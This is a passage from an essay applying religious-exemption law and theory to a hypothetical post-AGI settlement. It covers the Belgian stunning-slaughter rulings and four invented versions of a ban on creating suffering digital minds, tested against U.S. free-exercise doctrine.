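If justice does require some exemptions, lawmakers have to choose among the people who ask for them. In *Religious Freedom and the Constitution* (2007), the American constitutional scholars Christopher Eisgruber and Lawrence Sager proposed a test of equal regard. They asked whether government shows a minority's deep commitments the same concern it shows other people's serious interests. They rejected the idea that religion deserves special privileges, and they did not want judges to balance each believer's loss against the public good.

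The police department in Newark, New Jersey, failed this test. It required officers to shave and exempted men with a skin condition, but not two Sunni Muslim officers who believed they had a religious duty to grow beards. A federal appeals court ruled for the two officers in 1999. The department had accepted that a medical problem could outweigh its wish for a uniform appearance, and it had no good reason to treat a religious duty as less serious.

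When a law has no exceptions, judges have to ask what lawmakers would have done if it had burdened the majority's deep commitments. McConnell asked a similar question about the majority's sacraments, but he was defending a special right for religion.

The thought experiment should imagine lawmakers who care as much about the victims as the real ones do and differ only in what their own faith requires. Otherwise it would count against a ban on human sacrifice, because a majority that believed in the practice would not have banned it. Delegates who thought wasted matter was a grave harm might therefore keep the cap even if their own faith required shrines. If they would instead have looked for another way to save matter, they owe the shrine-builders the same effort.

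The American legal philosopher Brian Leiter (2014), in *Reply to Five Critics of Why Tolerate Religion?*, defends an account in which religions make absolute demands on their followers, include some beliefs held regardless of the evidence, and offer consolation for suffering and death. He finds nothing in these features that would justify tolerating religious conscience more than secular conscience.

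Leiter's main example is a Sikh boy who has to carry a kirpan, a ceremonial dagger, to school. Canada's Supreme Court allowed this in 2006, on condition that the dagger was sealed inside the boy's clothing. In *Why Tolerate Religion?*, Leiter compared the Sikh with a country boy whose family has passed a knife from father to son for generations. The second boy would almost certainly lose in court, though carrying the knife might matter to him just as much. But Leiter did not want to excuse everyone who sincerely objected to a law, because courts could not reliably identify such people. He would therefore allow exemptions only where they put no burden or risk on others.

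François Boucher and Cécile Laborde, two of Leiter's critics, objected that exemptions ask for more than toleration normally does. Leiter answers that a school that disapproves of weapons but allows a dagger is tolerating it, since toleration means putting up with something one dislikes. This is convincing about daggers but less so about the Saturday court sittings in Pennsylvania, because judges could have scheduled those without disapproving of the Jewish Sabbath.

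Leiter's approach has an advantage for a settlement whose value systems are not all religious. He accepts that if the views of the secular philosopher Ronald Dworkin had attracted a church, its followers would have as good a claim to an exemption as Catholics. The shrine-builders would not have to prove that they had a religion, and they might qualify for one of Leiter's rare exemptions if their shrines did no harm outside their share.

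Laborde's *Liberalism's Religion* (2017) developed a more generous account, which aims to protect integrity, meaning a person's ability to live by their convictions about how they ought to live. Those convictions may be religious or secular, but they must be sincere and not morally abhorrent. She identified two ways a law can be unfair. It may restrict some people's integrity too much for the good it does, especially if lawmakers could achieve the same good in another way. Or it may let the majority combine its convictions with ordinary opportunities, such as a job with Sundays off, while making the minority choose between them.

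*Cultural exemptions, equality and basic interests* (2010) also defends exemptions as a matter of justice, but appeals to people's basic interests and to the importance of self-respect for democratic citizens.

An Israeli case shows how hard it is to decide which commitments count as matters of integrity. During the first Gulf War, the state gave its citizens gas masks, with a more expensive type for ultra-Orthodox men that fit over a beard. Akiva Nof, who had a beard but no religious reason for it, asked for the same mask without claiming that shaving would violate a duty. Israel's Supreme Court ruled for him, and Justice Mazza reasoned that a beard can be part of a man's identity and dignity. Laborde protects some identity commitments as well as duties, but the more of them she includes, the less her account differs from one that protects strong preferences. Barry's solution would have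 been better here. The state could have given the beard-fitting mask to anyone with a beard, without asking why he had grown it.

### Stunning before slaughter in Belgium

A Belgian law of 1986 required people to stun animals before killing them, with an exception for religious rites. Several attempts to abolish the exception failed in the national parliament, and the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, warned in 2006 that abolition would restrict religious freedom too much. After control over animal welfare passed to Belgium's three regions in 2014, Flanders and Wallonia abolished the exception and Brussels kept it. *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, records that the Flemish parliament voted for abolition by 88 to none and the Walloon parliament by 66 to none, with four abstentions in total.

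The two regions tried to compromise with believers by requiring reversible stunning for religious slaughter. In this method, an electric shock makes the animal unconscious, but it would wake up unharmed if nobody cut its throat. The method was not yet reliable for cattle, so slaughterers could for the time being stun them immediately after the cut. In Flanders, anyone who broke the rule risked up to five years in prison.

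Muslim organisations and Jewish and Muslim individuals challenged the rules. The Jewish applicants said any stunning made the meat non-kosher. The Muslim applicants said they could no longer carry out the Feast of the Sacrifice properly, and that imported halal meat was more expensive and forced them to rely on religious standards set in other countries. Not all Jews and Muslims object to reversible stunning, but the judges rightly refused to decide which of them understood their religion correctly.

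The evidence that stunning reduces suffering was much better than anything Chief Justice Waite had offered against polygamy. In 2004 the European Food Safety Authority advised always stunning animals before slaughter. It estimated that an unstunned sheep can stay conscious for up to 20 seconds after the cut, and a cow for up to two minutes. Flemish lawmakers also relied on research showing that stunning does not stop an animal from bleeding out, which both religions require. The applicants replied that the studies contained errors, that stunning can itself hurt, and that ritual slaughter accounts for only a small fraction of the animals killed in Belgium, which may be true but does not make the killing less painful for those animals.

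The EU Court of Justice considered the Flemish rule first, in December 2020. EU law requires stunning and exempts religious slaughter, but it also lets countries adopt stricter rules. The court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, thought that the religious exception gave effect to a fundamental right, as Law and Pluralism's *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan, Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België* (2020) records. The court did not follow his advice. It accepted that Flanders had restricted religious freedom, but found the restriction proportionate for these reasons:

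- The rule affected only one aspect of the rite and did not ban ritual slaughter itself.
- Scientists agreed that prior stunning was the best way to reduce suffering.
- European countries disagreed about ritual slaughter, so each needed broad discretion.
- Believers could still buy imported meat from unstunned animals.

*Religious Slaughtering, a Stunning Matter*, a commentary on the ruling, welcomes the result for animals but finds parts of the reasoning poorly thought out. The argument that the restriction affects only "one aspect" of the rite is certainly weak, since the same could be said of a government that allowed Mass but banned wine. The Jewish applicants could not eat the meat at all if the animal had been stunned.

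The case then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe. A panel of seven judges unanimously upheld the rules in February 2024. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments limit religious practice only for certain listed purposes, which include protecting "public morals" but do not mention animal welfare. The judges decided for the first time that public morals could include animal welfare. They cited the court's earlier acceptance of Britain's ban on fox hunting, similar slaughter laws in other countries, and the almost unanimous votes in the two regional parliaments.

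The judges relied largely on how carefully the regional lawmakers and the lower courts had weighed religious freedom, rather than examining every alternative themselves. There had been long consultations with religious leaders, vets and animal welfare groups. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Unkindest Cut of All?* criticises the court for its "unwillingness to engage properly" with religious freedom. Three of the judges agreed with the result but objected to a sentence in the judgment suggesting that a government must always choose the least restrictive way of reaching its goal. One of them, Judge Saadet Yüksel, also wanted the court to look harder at how the Belgian authorities had balanced animal welfare against religious freedom.

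Appealing to public morals is a dangerous way to defend Belgium's ban on slaughter without stunning, even if the cause is good. Belgian majorities disapproved of the practice, but a minority needs religious freedom most when the majority disapproves of what it does. The same reasoning might support a ban on circumcision in a region that found it offensive. The animals' pain is a better reason for the slaughter ban. Patten argues that people should have as much room to pursue their aims as the reasonable claims of others allow, and that a neighbour's dislike is not such a claim. He leaves open whether animals are among the "others". If they are, the ban protected victims, and a believer cannot dismiss it as mere disapproval.

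The applicants' best argument was about hunting. As in Hialeah, hunters and anglers could carry on, although their prey may suffer too. The EU judges answered that hunting and recreational fishing would be meaningless if people had to stun the animals first. The European Court of Human Rights added that hunters kill wild animals in very different conditions from those in a slaughterhouse. It found the two situations too different to compare, so Belgium did not have to justify treating them differently. The regions had also exempted pest control, but the applicants raised this too late for the judges to consider.

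This answer is unsatisfying because it explains why a hunter cannot stun a deer before shooting it, but not why the hunter may shoot it for sport. The Jewish applicants could equally say that kosher slaughter becomes meaningless if the animal is stunned. GAIA, an animal welfare group that took part in the case, made the better argument that people owe farm animals more than wild animals because farm animals are in their care. That is a real moral difference, but it is hard to believe that it makes a deer's pain unimportant.

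The more easily believers can import meat from unstunned animals, the less the ban burdens them, but the more animals suffer elsewhere to supply it. Belgium's Constitutional Court replied that the regions could not legally stop imports from other EU countries and were entitled to do what they could at home. That is a fair defence of the lawmakers, but the ban may still have moved some of the suffering instead of preventing it. The shrine-builders would not have the option of importing, because nobody could import a planet-sized shrine.

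Equal regard raises the most serious doubt about the Belgian rules. The lawmakers spent years considering the religious objections, which is more than many majorities do, but they still let people hurt animals for recreation. Leiter would probably uphold the rules if the animals count among those an exemption would burden. On Laborde's account, the answer depends more on whether the regions could have protected the animals almost as well in another way.

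The two Belgian regions could probably have reduced the animals' suffering without banning the rite for every believer. Estonia, Lithuania and Slovakia require slaughterers to stun an animal at the moment of the cut or immediately afterwards, and the Belgian regions accepted this method for cattle. The Flemish government argued that less restrictive measures would still leave severe suffering, and the judges in Strasbourg saw no serious evidence against this. But they did not explain why the method was acceptable for cattle, which stay conscious longer without stunning, and not for sheep. Some believers would reject this method too, and the case against exempting them would be stronger, because they would be asking to prolong an animal's pain when a quicker end was available. For believers who could accept it, the regions banned a rite to spare a sheep a few more seconds of pain, while still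 allowing hunting, in which a wounded deer can escape into the woods and be lost.

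## Testing four versions of a ban on creating suffering minds

The shrine-builders are easy to sympathise with because their shrines hurt nobody. Ritual slaughter is a harder case because it hurts the sheep. A settlement on how to share the future might face an even harder one, a value system whose central project is to make others suffer. Most people would want to ban that project, although the ban would shut the value system out almost completely. Delegates could write the ban in several ways, some much fairer than others.

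### An invented settlement

Suppose delegates divide the future into 100 equal shares among three groups. The majority has fairly ordinary tastes and holds 70 shares. A community devoted to wild nature holds 20, which it wants to fill with ecosystems and then leave alone. Followers of a creed hold the last 10, and they create minds in order to punish them, which they regard as a sacred duty. One unit stands for a fixed and very large amount of severe suffering, which is equally bad whoever causes it. All the numbers are invented.

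| Holder | Shares | Units of suffering | Units per share | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | Entertainment (20) and research (10) |
| Nature community | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | Hunger, disease and predators |
| Punishing creed | 10 | 20 | 2 | Punishment of created minds |

The delegates consider four rules:

- **Version 1** bans severe suffering inflicted as punishment or worship. It stops 20 units, all of them in one creed, and leaves 80.
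- **Version 2** bans all severe suffering and stops 100 units. It removes the central project of the nature community and of the creed, but only a side activity of the majority.
- **Version 3** is Version 2 with a board that may waive the ban for good cause. The amount it stops depends on the board.
- **Version 4** is Version 2 with an exemption for research. It stops 90 units.

Small changes of wording could matter as much as these. If Version 2 forbade holders to "inflict" suffering rather than "cause" it, the nature community might escape the ban, because no one there inflicts parasites on the deer. Half of the suffering would then continue, even though the rule sounds universal.

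### Bans that people have proposed

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a ban that is wider than Version 2 in one respect. His *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a worldwide halt until 2050 to research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering would be in a machine, so nobody can calculate the risk of creating suffering on an enormous scale. He thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without that calculation. The ban could end early or continue after 2050, depending on what people learn.

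Metzinger's ban would rule out happy artificial minds along with miserable ones. That makes it over-inclusive, but he has a reasonable defence, since nobody can yet tell in advance which kind a project would produce. The ban is also nearly the opposite of Version 4, because research is the activity he most wants to stop. It would not restrict the nature community, although he describes the evolution of animals as the first explosion of suffering and would presumably not want it repeated on other planets.

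*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his argument is unsound as it stands and rests on a category error. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience* also doubted that a moratorium was the best policy and preferred enforceable laws on how people treat sentient AI. Experts are fairly friendly to a pause. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), only 8 of 65 participants thought that a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be bad. But the researchers had asked them to ignore whether it was feasible or enforceable, and many of the objections to a moratorium concern those two questions.

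Other proposals would regulate how people design or treat such minds. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) comes close to Version 2 by proposing that every organism above a certain threshold have a right to a peaceful life, free of abuse and exploitation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum standards requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. These standards would allow the punishing creed's victims to complain, but would not by themselves oblige anyone to let them go.

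None of these proposals singles out punishment or worship, so Version 1 has no counterpart among them. The example also omits some likely causes of suffering. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) lists painful experiments and abuse for entertainment among the things that conscious AI might endure, which matches the majority's 30 units. It also lists forced labour without rest and the strain of caring for distressed people. Metzinger adds that suffering could become commercially attractive if it made systems learn faster. If the majority's economy depended on suffering workers, Version 2 would be less lopsided and much less likely to pass, because the majority would lose something central too.

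### How each version fares

The nature community is not a religion, so applying the American tests here requires giving every value system the protection the Constitution gives religions. It also requires somebody with the authority to do so.

**Version 1** is not neutral, so *Smith* does not protect it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in the Hialeah case that a law is not neutral on its face if it refers to a religious practice in words that have no secular meaning. "Punishment" has a secular meaning, but "worship" hardly does in this setting. Only one of the three groups practices either, and the rule does not cover the nature community, which causes more suffering per share. The rule also fails under *Tandon*, because it lets the majority go on tormenting minds for fun.

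Version 1 does improve on Hialeah's ordinances in one way. The city banned sacrifices that did none of the harm it complained of, whereas Version 1 bans only practices that cause severe suffering. The rule is under-inclusive but not over-inclusive, and reformers who started with the practice that shocked them most might have written it innocently. They would still fail the test of equal regard, because the rule requires them to give up nothing. *Beyond Equal Liberty* quotes Eisgruber and Sager as saying that nobody should be "devalued on account of the spiritual foundations of their important commitments and projects". Version 1 does not meet that standard, since it lets people cause agony for amusement and forbids it only to those who think it sacred.

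**Version 2** passes the legal tests unless the record of the debate shows that the delegates meant to target someone. It has no waivers or exemptions, so *Smith* requires only a rational basis. *Tandon* doesn't help the objectors either, because believers cannot use its rule against a uniform limit, even one that burdens them disproportionately (Tebbe 2021, *The Principle and Politics of Equal Value*). Tebbe adds that a gap in a law's scope may count as an exemption, so the creed's members might object that Version 2 permits suffering just short of severe. The delegates could answer that milder suffering does less harm and is therefore not comparable.

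Drafters should not limit the ban to "unnecessary" suffering, because that would make Version 2 similar to Version 3. Hialeah's cruelty ordinance had the same qualifier, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as a system for judging people's individual reasons, so the city needed a compelling reason to reject religious ones.

Equal regard is more demanding. The delegates have to imagine that the majority's own central project caused severe suffering, and that they cared about the victims as much as they do now. Nobody can run that experiment, but Version 2 provides some evidence, because under it the majority gives up its research as well as its entertainment. People who didn't care about suffering would probably have kept the research.

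**Version 3** resembles a compromise described in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013). A robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want to ban it. The legislature lets the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. As Tomasik expects, this might well prevent a good deal of suffering while preserving the most crucial uses.

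The weakness is the phrase "good cause", which lets the board decide whose aims are worth somebody's pain. The majority would probably appoint most of the board's members, who would find it easier to sympathise with a medical researcher than with a priest of the punishing creed. Under *Fulton* the waiver power triggers strict scrutiny even if the board never uses it. The delegates could fix this with a set standard, such as allowing a project only if it will prevent more severe suffering than it causes and no painless method would work. The board would then check whether an applicant qualified, much as New York's schools check medical exemptions from vaccination. The creed would hardly ever qualify, but it might claim that its punishments saved other minds from hell, so the board would have to require evidence that does not depend on theology.

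**Version 4** is unlikely to be a disguised exclusion, since it stops 90 percent of the suffering and takes away the majority's own entertainment. It would probably survive under *Smith*, where the Court treated Oregon's drug law as general despite its exception for prescriptions. *Tandon* is a much bigger obstacle, because a mind in agony suffers as much in a laboratory as in a temple, and judges may not answer that research is a better reason for causing pain. If the delegates allow research with precautions, such as limits on how many minds suffer and for how long, the creed can offer to accept the same precautions. The delegates would then have to show that punishment was still more dangerous than research. In *Tandon*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated another court's warning that officials may not assume the worst of worshippers and the best of workers.

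It would be absurd if an exemption for painful medical research entitled a creed to ten units of torture. The delegates can avoid this by asking whether an exemption serves the rule's own purpose, as New York's medical exemption serves health. Research into how minds come to suffer might prevent far more pain than it causes, while painful research into faster starships would not. If 6 of the 10 research units come from research into suffering, a ban that exempts only that research would stop 94 units, and the delegates could defend it without saying that science matters more than religion. They would have to watch the exempt research closely, though, because Metzinger warns that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first produces it.

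| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units stopped | 20 | 100 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| *Hialeah* | Fails | Passes, unless the record shows hostility | Passes as written | Probably passes |
| *Smith* | Strict scrutiny | Rational basis | Strict scrutiny, because the board judges reasons | Probably rational basis |
| *Fulton* | No waiver to attack | No waiver to attack | Strict scrutiny, even if nobody gets a waiver | No waiver to attack |
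| *Tandon* | Strict scrutiny, because of entertainment | Rational basis | Strict scrutiny once the board excuses something comparable | Strict scrutiny, unless the research prevents suffering |
| Equal regard | Fails | Passes if the majority would accept it for a project of its own | Depends on the board's decisions | Doubtful, because the majority kept what it valued more |

### The claims of minds that never consented

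Version 2 closely resembles the case Justice Blackmun left open in 1993, a general law that sincerely aims to prevent cruelty. He remarked that the number of animal welfare groups that had filed briefs showed that nobody should treat the concern lightly. But Justice Souter wrote in the same case that an end to persecution "would mean precious little" to believers whom a neutral law still stopped from practising their religion. Two of the three groups in the example are in that position, because Version 2 bans what they wanted to do with their shares, even if nobody dislikes them.

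The case for an exemption was much stronger in the peyote dispute, because Smith and Black took the drug themselves and excusing them would have done little harm to others. Every exemption from Version 2 would create new victims. McConnell, who wanted a strong right to exemptions, thought it did not extend to injuring other people. American courts have refused exemptions over much smaller injuries than torture. The National Constitution Center's *Religious Liberty Is Equal Liberty* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court made a religious employer pay the minimum wage partly because an exemption would have lowered wages for other workers in the area.

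Unlike those workers, the punished minds could not vote or change jobs, and they did not choose to join the creed. Metzinger notes that future conscious machines have no representation in the politics of any country. They would have none among the delegates either, because they would not exist until the bargaining was over. Critics of *Smith* argue that courts should protect small religions because legislatures overlook them. Here that argument favours the ban, because the creed has ten shares and presumably a delegate, while the minds it plans to create have nobody to represent them.

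The punished minds have a complaint of their own, so a ban doesn't have to rely on the delegates' ethics. The creed's followers can hardly deny that these minds dislike being punished, since that is the purpose of punishing them. The followers might object that the delegates are taking sides on whether some suffering is good, a question that a settlement among rival value systems was supposed to leave alone. This would be a good objection to a ban that relied on the delegates' disgust, as Belgium's appeal to public morals partly did.

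A creed might try to avoid the ban by designing minds that consent to their punishment. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a thought experiment by Petersen about a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes people to order. Petersen argues that it is permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. The creed could similarly order penitents who want to be whipped. Metzinger counts an experience as negative if the one who has it would avoid it given the choice. If the penitents would really choose the whip, they may not be suffering in his sense, and Version 2 might not cover them. But then it is doubtful whether the creed is punishing anyone. If they hate the pain and accept it only because their makers gave them an overriding wish to obey, their consent should count for very little, because the makers produced it.

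The creed could also say that its victims owe it their existence, so it has not made them worse off. This defence is weak for a life that consists mostly of punishment, but stronger for the nature community, whose animals may have good days as well as terrible ones. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives bads such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. By that estimate, the ecosystems would need 200 to 500 units of happiness to outweigh their 50 units of severe suffering. They might contain that much, but one animal's happiness does not help another that a parasite is eating alive.

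Version 2 does burden the groups unequally. The nature community and the creed, which hold 30 shares between them, lose their central projects, while the majority, which holds 70, loses some pastimes and experiments. But the two smaller groups would cause 70 of the 100 units of suffering, so any effective rule against suffering would fall mainly on them. Their larger part in the suffering would not by itself justify the rule if the harm were slight or the victims had agreed to it. Severe suffering in minds that never agreed to it is a strong enough reason for the rule, however deeply the people causing it care about what they are doing.

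### Whether figures that feel nothing would be enough

Under strict scrutiny, the delegates would have to show that no milder rule would protect the minds equally well. The obvious milder rule would let the creed punish lifelike figures that feel nothing. Metzinger thinks suffering requires several conditions at once, including consciousness and a conscious model of oneself, so blocking any one would prevent it. On his view, a figure with a face, a voice and a convincing scream would not suffer if its builder left out the conscious model of itself.

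Whether the creed's members would accept this depends on what they think punishment is for. If the rite is meant to teach the congregation about justice, a figure might do as well as an actor in a passion play. If they believe that the universe is incomplete until guilty minds have suffered, a figure is useless, because it cannot be guilty or suffer. Members might disagree, as Muslims do about stunning animals before slaughter, and a judge should not decide which of them understands the faith correctly.

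The judge doesn't need to, because all four versions ban only real suffering and so already permit figures. Members who can worship with figures lose fairly little. No milder rule would accommodate the rest, because they want the harm the rule exists to prevent. Belgian lawmakers could have spared sheep most of their pain and still allowed some believers a form of the rite, but no similar compromise is possible for someone who insists on real suffering.

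Inspectors would still have to know which figures feel nothing, and experts disagree about this even for present systems. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes sceptics who deny that systems built like today's are sentient or likely to become so, but it also cites an argument by Dung that AI suffering is a serious near-term risk. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a cautious policy from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which only systems whose sentience or lack of it is clear to experts would be mass-produced. The creed might find figures that clearly feel nothing too crude. A figure that wept and pleaded for mercy more convincingly might satisfy more worshippers, but the public might also find it harder to believe that it felt nothing.

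Substitutes seem more promising for the nature community, which does not need its animals to suffer the way the creed needs its victims to. Tomasik suggests robot animals whose consciousness switches off when a predator eats them, or simulated wildlife without the suffering. Some nature lovers would refuse these, and Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support."

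Tomasik also imagines a bargain between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. Each side has an even chance of taking control of everything, so each can expect 50 points out of 100. If they agree instead to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, each side might get about 60 points for certain. A similar deal would cut the nature community's suffering from 50 units to 20, if every animal suffers about equally, and would preserve much of the community's project. Strict scrutiny might well require the delegates to consider it.

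But the punishing creed also causes 20 units. If the delegates let the nature community keep 20, the creed can ask for the same treatment under *Tandon*, or offer to cut its own by 60 percent and keep 8. The delegates could reply that suffering is the purpose of the creed's project but only a side effect of the community's. Judges are not supposed to compare people's reasons, but this difference also affects the risk. Nature lovers may accept painless methods as these improve, and they have little reason to cheat on a limit. The creed wants as much punishment as it can get, so its limits would be harder to enforce. This might justify treating the two differently, though a judge who applied *Tandon* mechanically could miss it.

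Paying the creed to stop would be gentler than banning its rites. Tomasik proposes that people who want to prevent suffering could give up stars and planets if others agree to use painless algorithms. This could work with a company that only wants its robots to learn quickly. It would probably work badly with the creed because, as Tomasik notes, people often become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money. Payment would also reward anyone who could plausibly threaten to create suffering minds, the kind of extortion the Forethought essay warns about. The delegates can therefore reasonably refuse to pay for every victim's safety.

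### Widening the ban or lifting it

Version 1 would probably fail strict scrutiny, because delegates who allow four fifths of the suffering can hardly claim a compelling interest in preventing it. A judge could strike the rule down, or the delegates could replace it with Version 2. Either change would put the creed and the majority under the same rule, but the first would let the creed go ahead and raise total suffering from 80 units to 100, while the second would reduce it to zero.

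Blackmun's opinion in the Hialeah case supports widening the ban. He wrote that if a state's goal is important enough to justify banning a religious practice, the state "will not and must not stop at religiously motivated activity." This is a reason to strike down a ban when the government does not really care about the goal, but it also means that a government that does care should apply the ban to itself.

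American courts sometimes widen a rule by removing an exception. Congress had banned automated calls to mobile phones, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make such calls argued that the exemption discriminated between kinds of speech, so the whole ban should be struck down. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed about the discrimination but removed only the exemption, so the consultants still could not make their calls. Justice Gorsuch objected that this gave the consultants no relief and took away the rights of debt collectors who were not part of the case.

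A judge could treat Version 4 in the same way and delete the exemption for research. Version 1 has no exemption, but the judge could strike out the words "as punishment or worship". That would leave a ban on all inflicted suffering, which the delegates never voted for and which might end the nature community's project through an unrelated lawsuit. It would be better to declare the rule unfair but keep it in force for a limited time. Canada's Supreme Court did this in 2013, when it struck down several prostitution laws but gave Parliament a year to replace them. The delegates would then have to choose between a wider ban and none, and the creed could not start punishing anyone while they decided.

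If the majority refused to give up its entertainment, that would be strong evidence that it had never cared much about suffering and had mainly wanted to be rid of the creed. A judge who left Version 1 in place anyway would be rewarding hypocrisy, and delegates elsewhere might learn to ban whatever harm their enemies did while exempting their own. This is a good reason to lift a ban on slight harms but not a ban on torture, because the minds the creed would create have done nothing to deserve suffering for the majority's bad faith. The creed is entitled to complain that the majority's pastimes are still legal, and the fair response is to ban those pastimes too.

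The creed is also entitled to a ban that covers only the conduct. It should keep its ten shares, and its members should remain free to preach that punishment is holy, to build figures, and to look for another use for its star systems. If the delegates confiscated the shares because members still believed in punishing minds, they would be imposing a creed condition and treating those members much as Idaho treated Samuel Davis.

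## What a settlement of the future lacks that a constitution has

A settlement of the future might have no independent court, no text older than its disputes and no practical way to repeal anything. A judge can give delegates a year to rewrite an unfair ban only if every holder obeys the court. Free-exercise law presupposes such a court. It also relies on a text older than the disputes it governs. The states ratified the First Amendment in 1791, and Joseph Smith founded the Mormon Church in 1830, so nobody could have worded the amendment with Mormons in mind. American legislatures can also repeal their mistakes.

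### Rule-makers who hold shares

Delegates who hold shares might gain directly from another holder's breach, if forfeited star systems go to the other holders. Hialeah's council members disliked Santeria, but they did not stand to gain the church's building. American courts have disqualified judges over stakes much smaller than a star system. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor who tried people under Prohibition laws received his costs only when he convicted them. He made $12 from Ed Tumey's conviction, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

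The delegates could remove this temptation by agreeing in advance that no holder may receive a forfeited share. The share could stay unassigned, or pass to members of the same group who had not broken the rule. But this agreement would not prevent forfeitures motivated by dislike of a group. Justice Bradley called the Mormon Church's teaching nefarious even though he had no claim on its property.

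Writing the rules early would help more, because people who do not yet know which groups will be strong have less reason to favour any of them. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit instead of bargaining power. The paper behind it, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), adds that some of these deals are possible only while the uncertainty lasts, so people must make them before they have had much time to reflect.

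But people who know less about their own prospects also know less about everything else. Delegates who listed forbidden acts before anyone understood which minds can suffer would probably forbid some harmless things and miss some terrible ones. It would be safer to set a test that later conditions must pass, such as binding everybody who causes the same harm. The Forethought post also proposes safeguards on early deals, including a cap on how much of the future anyone can stake and a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made.

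### Terms that nobody can change

Oregon gave religious peyote users a defence a year after the Supreme Court ruled against Alfred Smith. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think this capacity to correct errors is one of democracy's main strengths. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they point out that losers accept an election because they may win a later one. They expect error correction to matter even more in the far future, when policies will be harder to judge in advance and long-lived rulers could keep bad ones in place for longer.

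The shrine-builders might never win a later vote. If shares are fixed and their holders keep the same values for millions of years, the same groups will outvote them every time. They need some protections that a majority cannot repeal, and Goldstein and Salib agree that certain rules should be beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the Bill of Rights is. William MacAskill drew a similar lesson from the US Constitutional Convention in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, describing its members as "locking in a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself". Applied to a settlement, this suggests making the protections permanent and leaving most of the bans open to change.

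Distance could defeat the plan. Even at the speed of light, news of a repeal would take about 2.5 million years to reach shrine-builders in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry more distant galaxies beyond the reach of any signal. The terms sent with the first ships would therefore be close to permanent, whatever the charter provided.

### Nowhere else to go

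The Mormons moved to Utah to escape hostile neighbours, and in the 1880s some polygamous families moved again, to Mexico and to what is now Alberta. Emigration was hard, but it put some limit on what one government could do to them. A settlement that covered every reachable galaxy would leave people nowhere to move. If its delegates banned something valuable by mistake, no society outside the settlement could show them its value.

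This is a reason to have few conditions that apply everywhere. Goldstein and Salib imagine a federation whose common rules get weaker as they cover more territory. A cap on uninhabited structures might then apply only in one cluster of stars whose residents were short of matter, while a ban on torture applied to everyone.

### Shares that belong to a creed

The Free Exercise Clause protects people, who can change their religion and keep their homes. If a settlement assigns a share to the holders of a value system, a member who stops believing may lose any claim to it. Every share assigned this way carries a creed condition, even if its conduct conditions are fair.

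A dispute of this kind arose in Scotland after 1900, when most of the Free Church of Scotland merged with another Presbyterian church. A small minority stayed out, saying that the others had abandoned the founding principles. In 1904 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed and awarded the minority all of the church's property, because donors had given it for those principles. The minority could not use it all, so Parliament passed an act the next year to divide it. Holders of distant galaxies might have no parliament that could do the same. In the United States, the Supreme Court has forbidden judges since 1969 to decide which side of a divided church has kept the true doctrine.

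It would be better to give shares to persons, who could pool them with others who had the same aims and withdraw them if they changed their minds. But groups could then gain shares by multiplying their members. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power would get the most votes, and shares would have the same problem. They suggest limiting AIs' total fraction of the vote or the rate at which AIs reproduce. The delegates could instead give shares only to persons who existed on a fixed date, although minds created later would then depend on gifts and inheritance.

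### Conditions accepted in a bargain

Neutrality might not matter if every holder signed the terms. It protects people from rules that others impose on them, and a term that both sides accepted is not imposed. Many good bargains also target a particular party. If one group gives another ten star systems to stop a cruel rite, the condition targets a single creed, but a judge who voided it for lack of neutrality would leave both groups and the rite's victims worse off.

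But what people accept depends on what they expect if they refuse. In their essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the outcome of bargaining depends heavily on the balance of power and on what would happen without a deal. A standard model by the mathematician John Nash shows how. When both sides value every star system equally, each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose a majority and the shrine-builders are dividing 100 systems:

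- If failure would mean a war that left the majority with 80 systems and the shrine-builders with none, the deal adds 20, and they agree on 90 and 10.
- If failure would leave each side with 40, the deal again adds 20, and they agree on 50 and 50.

The shrine-builders sign willingly in both cases. Their signature is evidence that they preferred the terms to no deal, which they might do even if the terms were very unfair.

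Goldstein and Salib expect bargaining to become much cheaper. They cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that when bargaining costs nothing, people reach an efficient result regardless of who starts with the legal right. If a shrine is worth 99 units to its builders and the saved matter is worth 1 to the majority, the builders will buy an exemption from the cap and build it. But the price could be anything between 1 and 99, so a majority that can pass bans could pass them just to sell exemptions.

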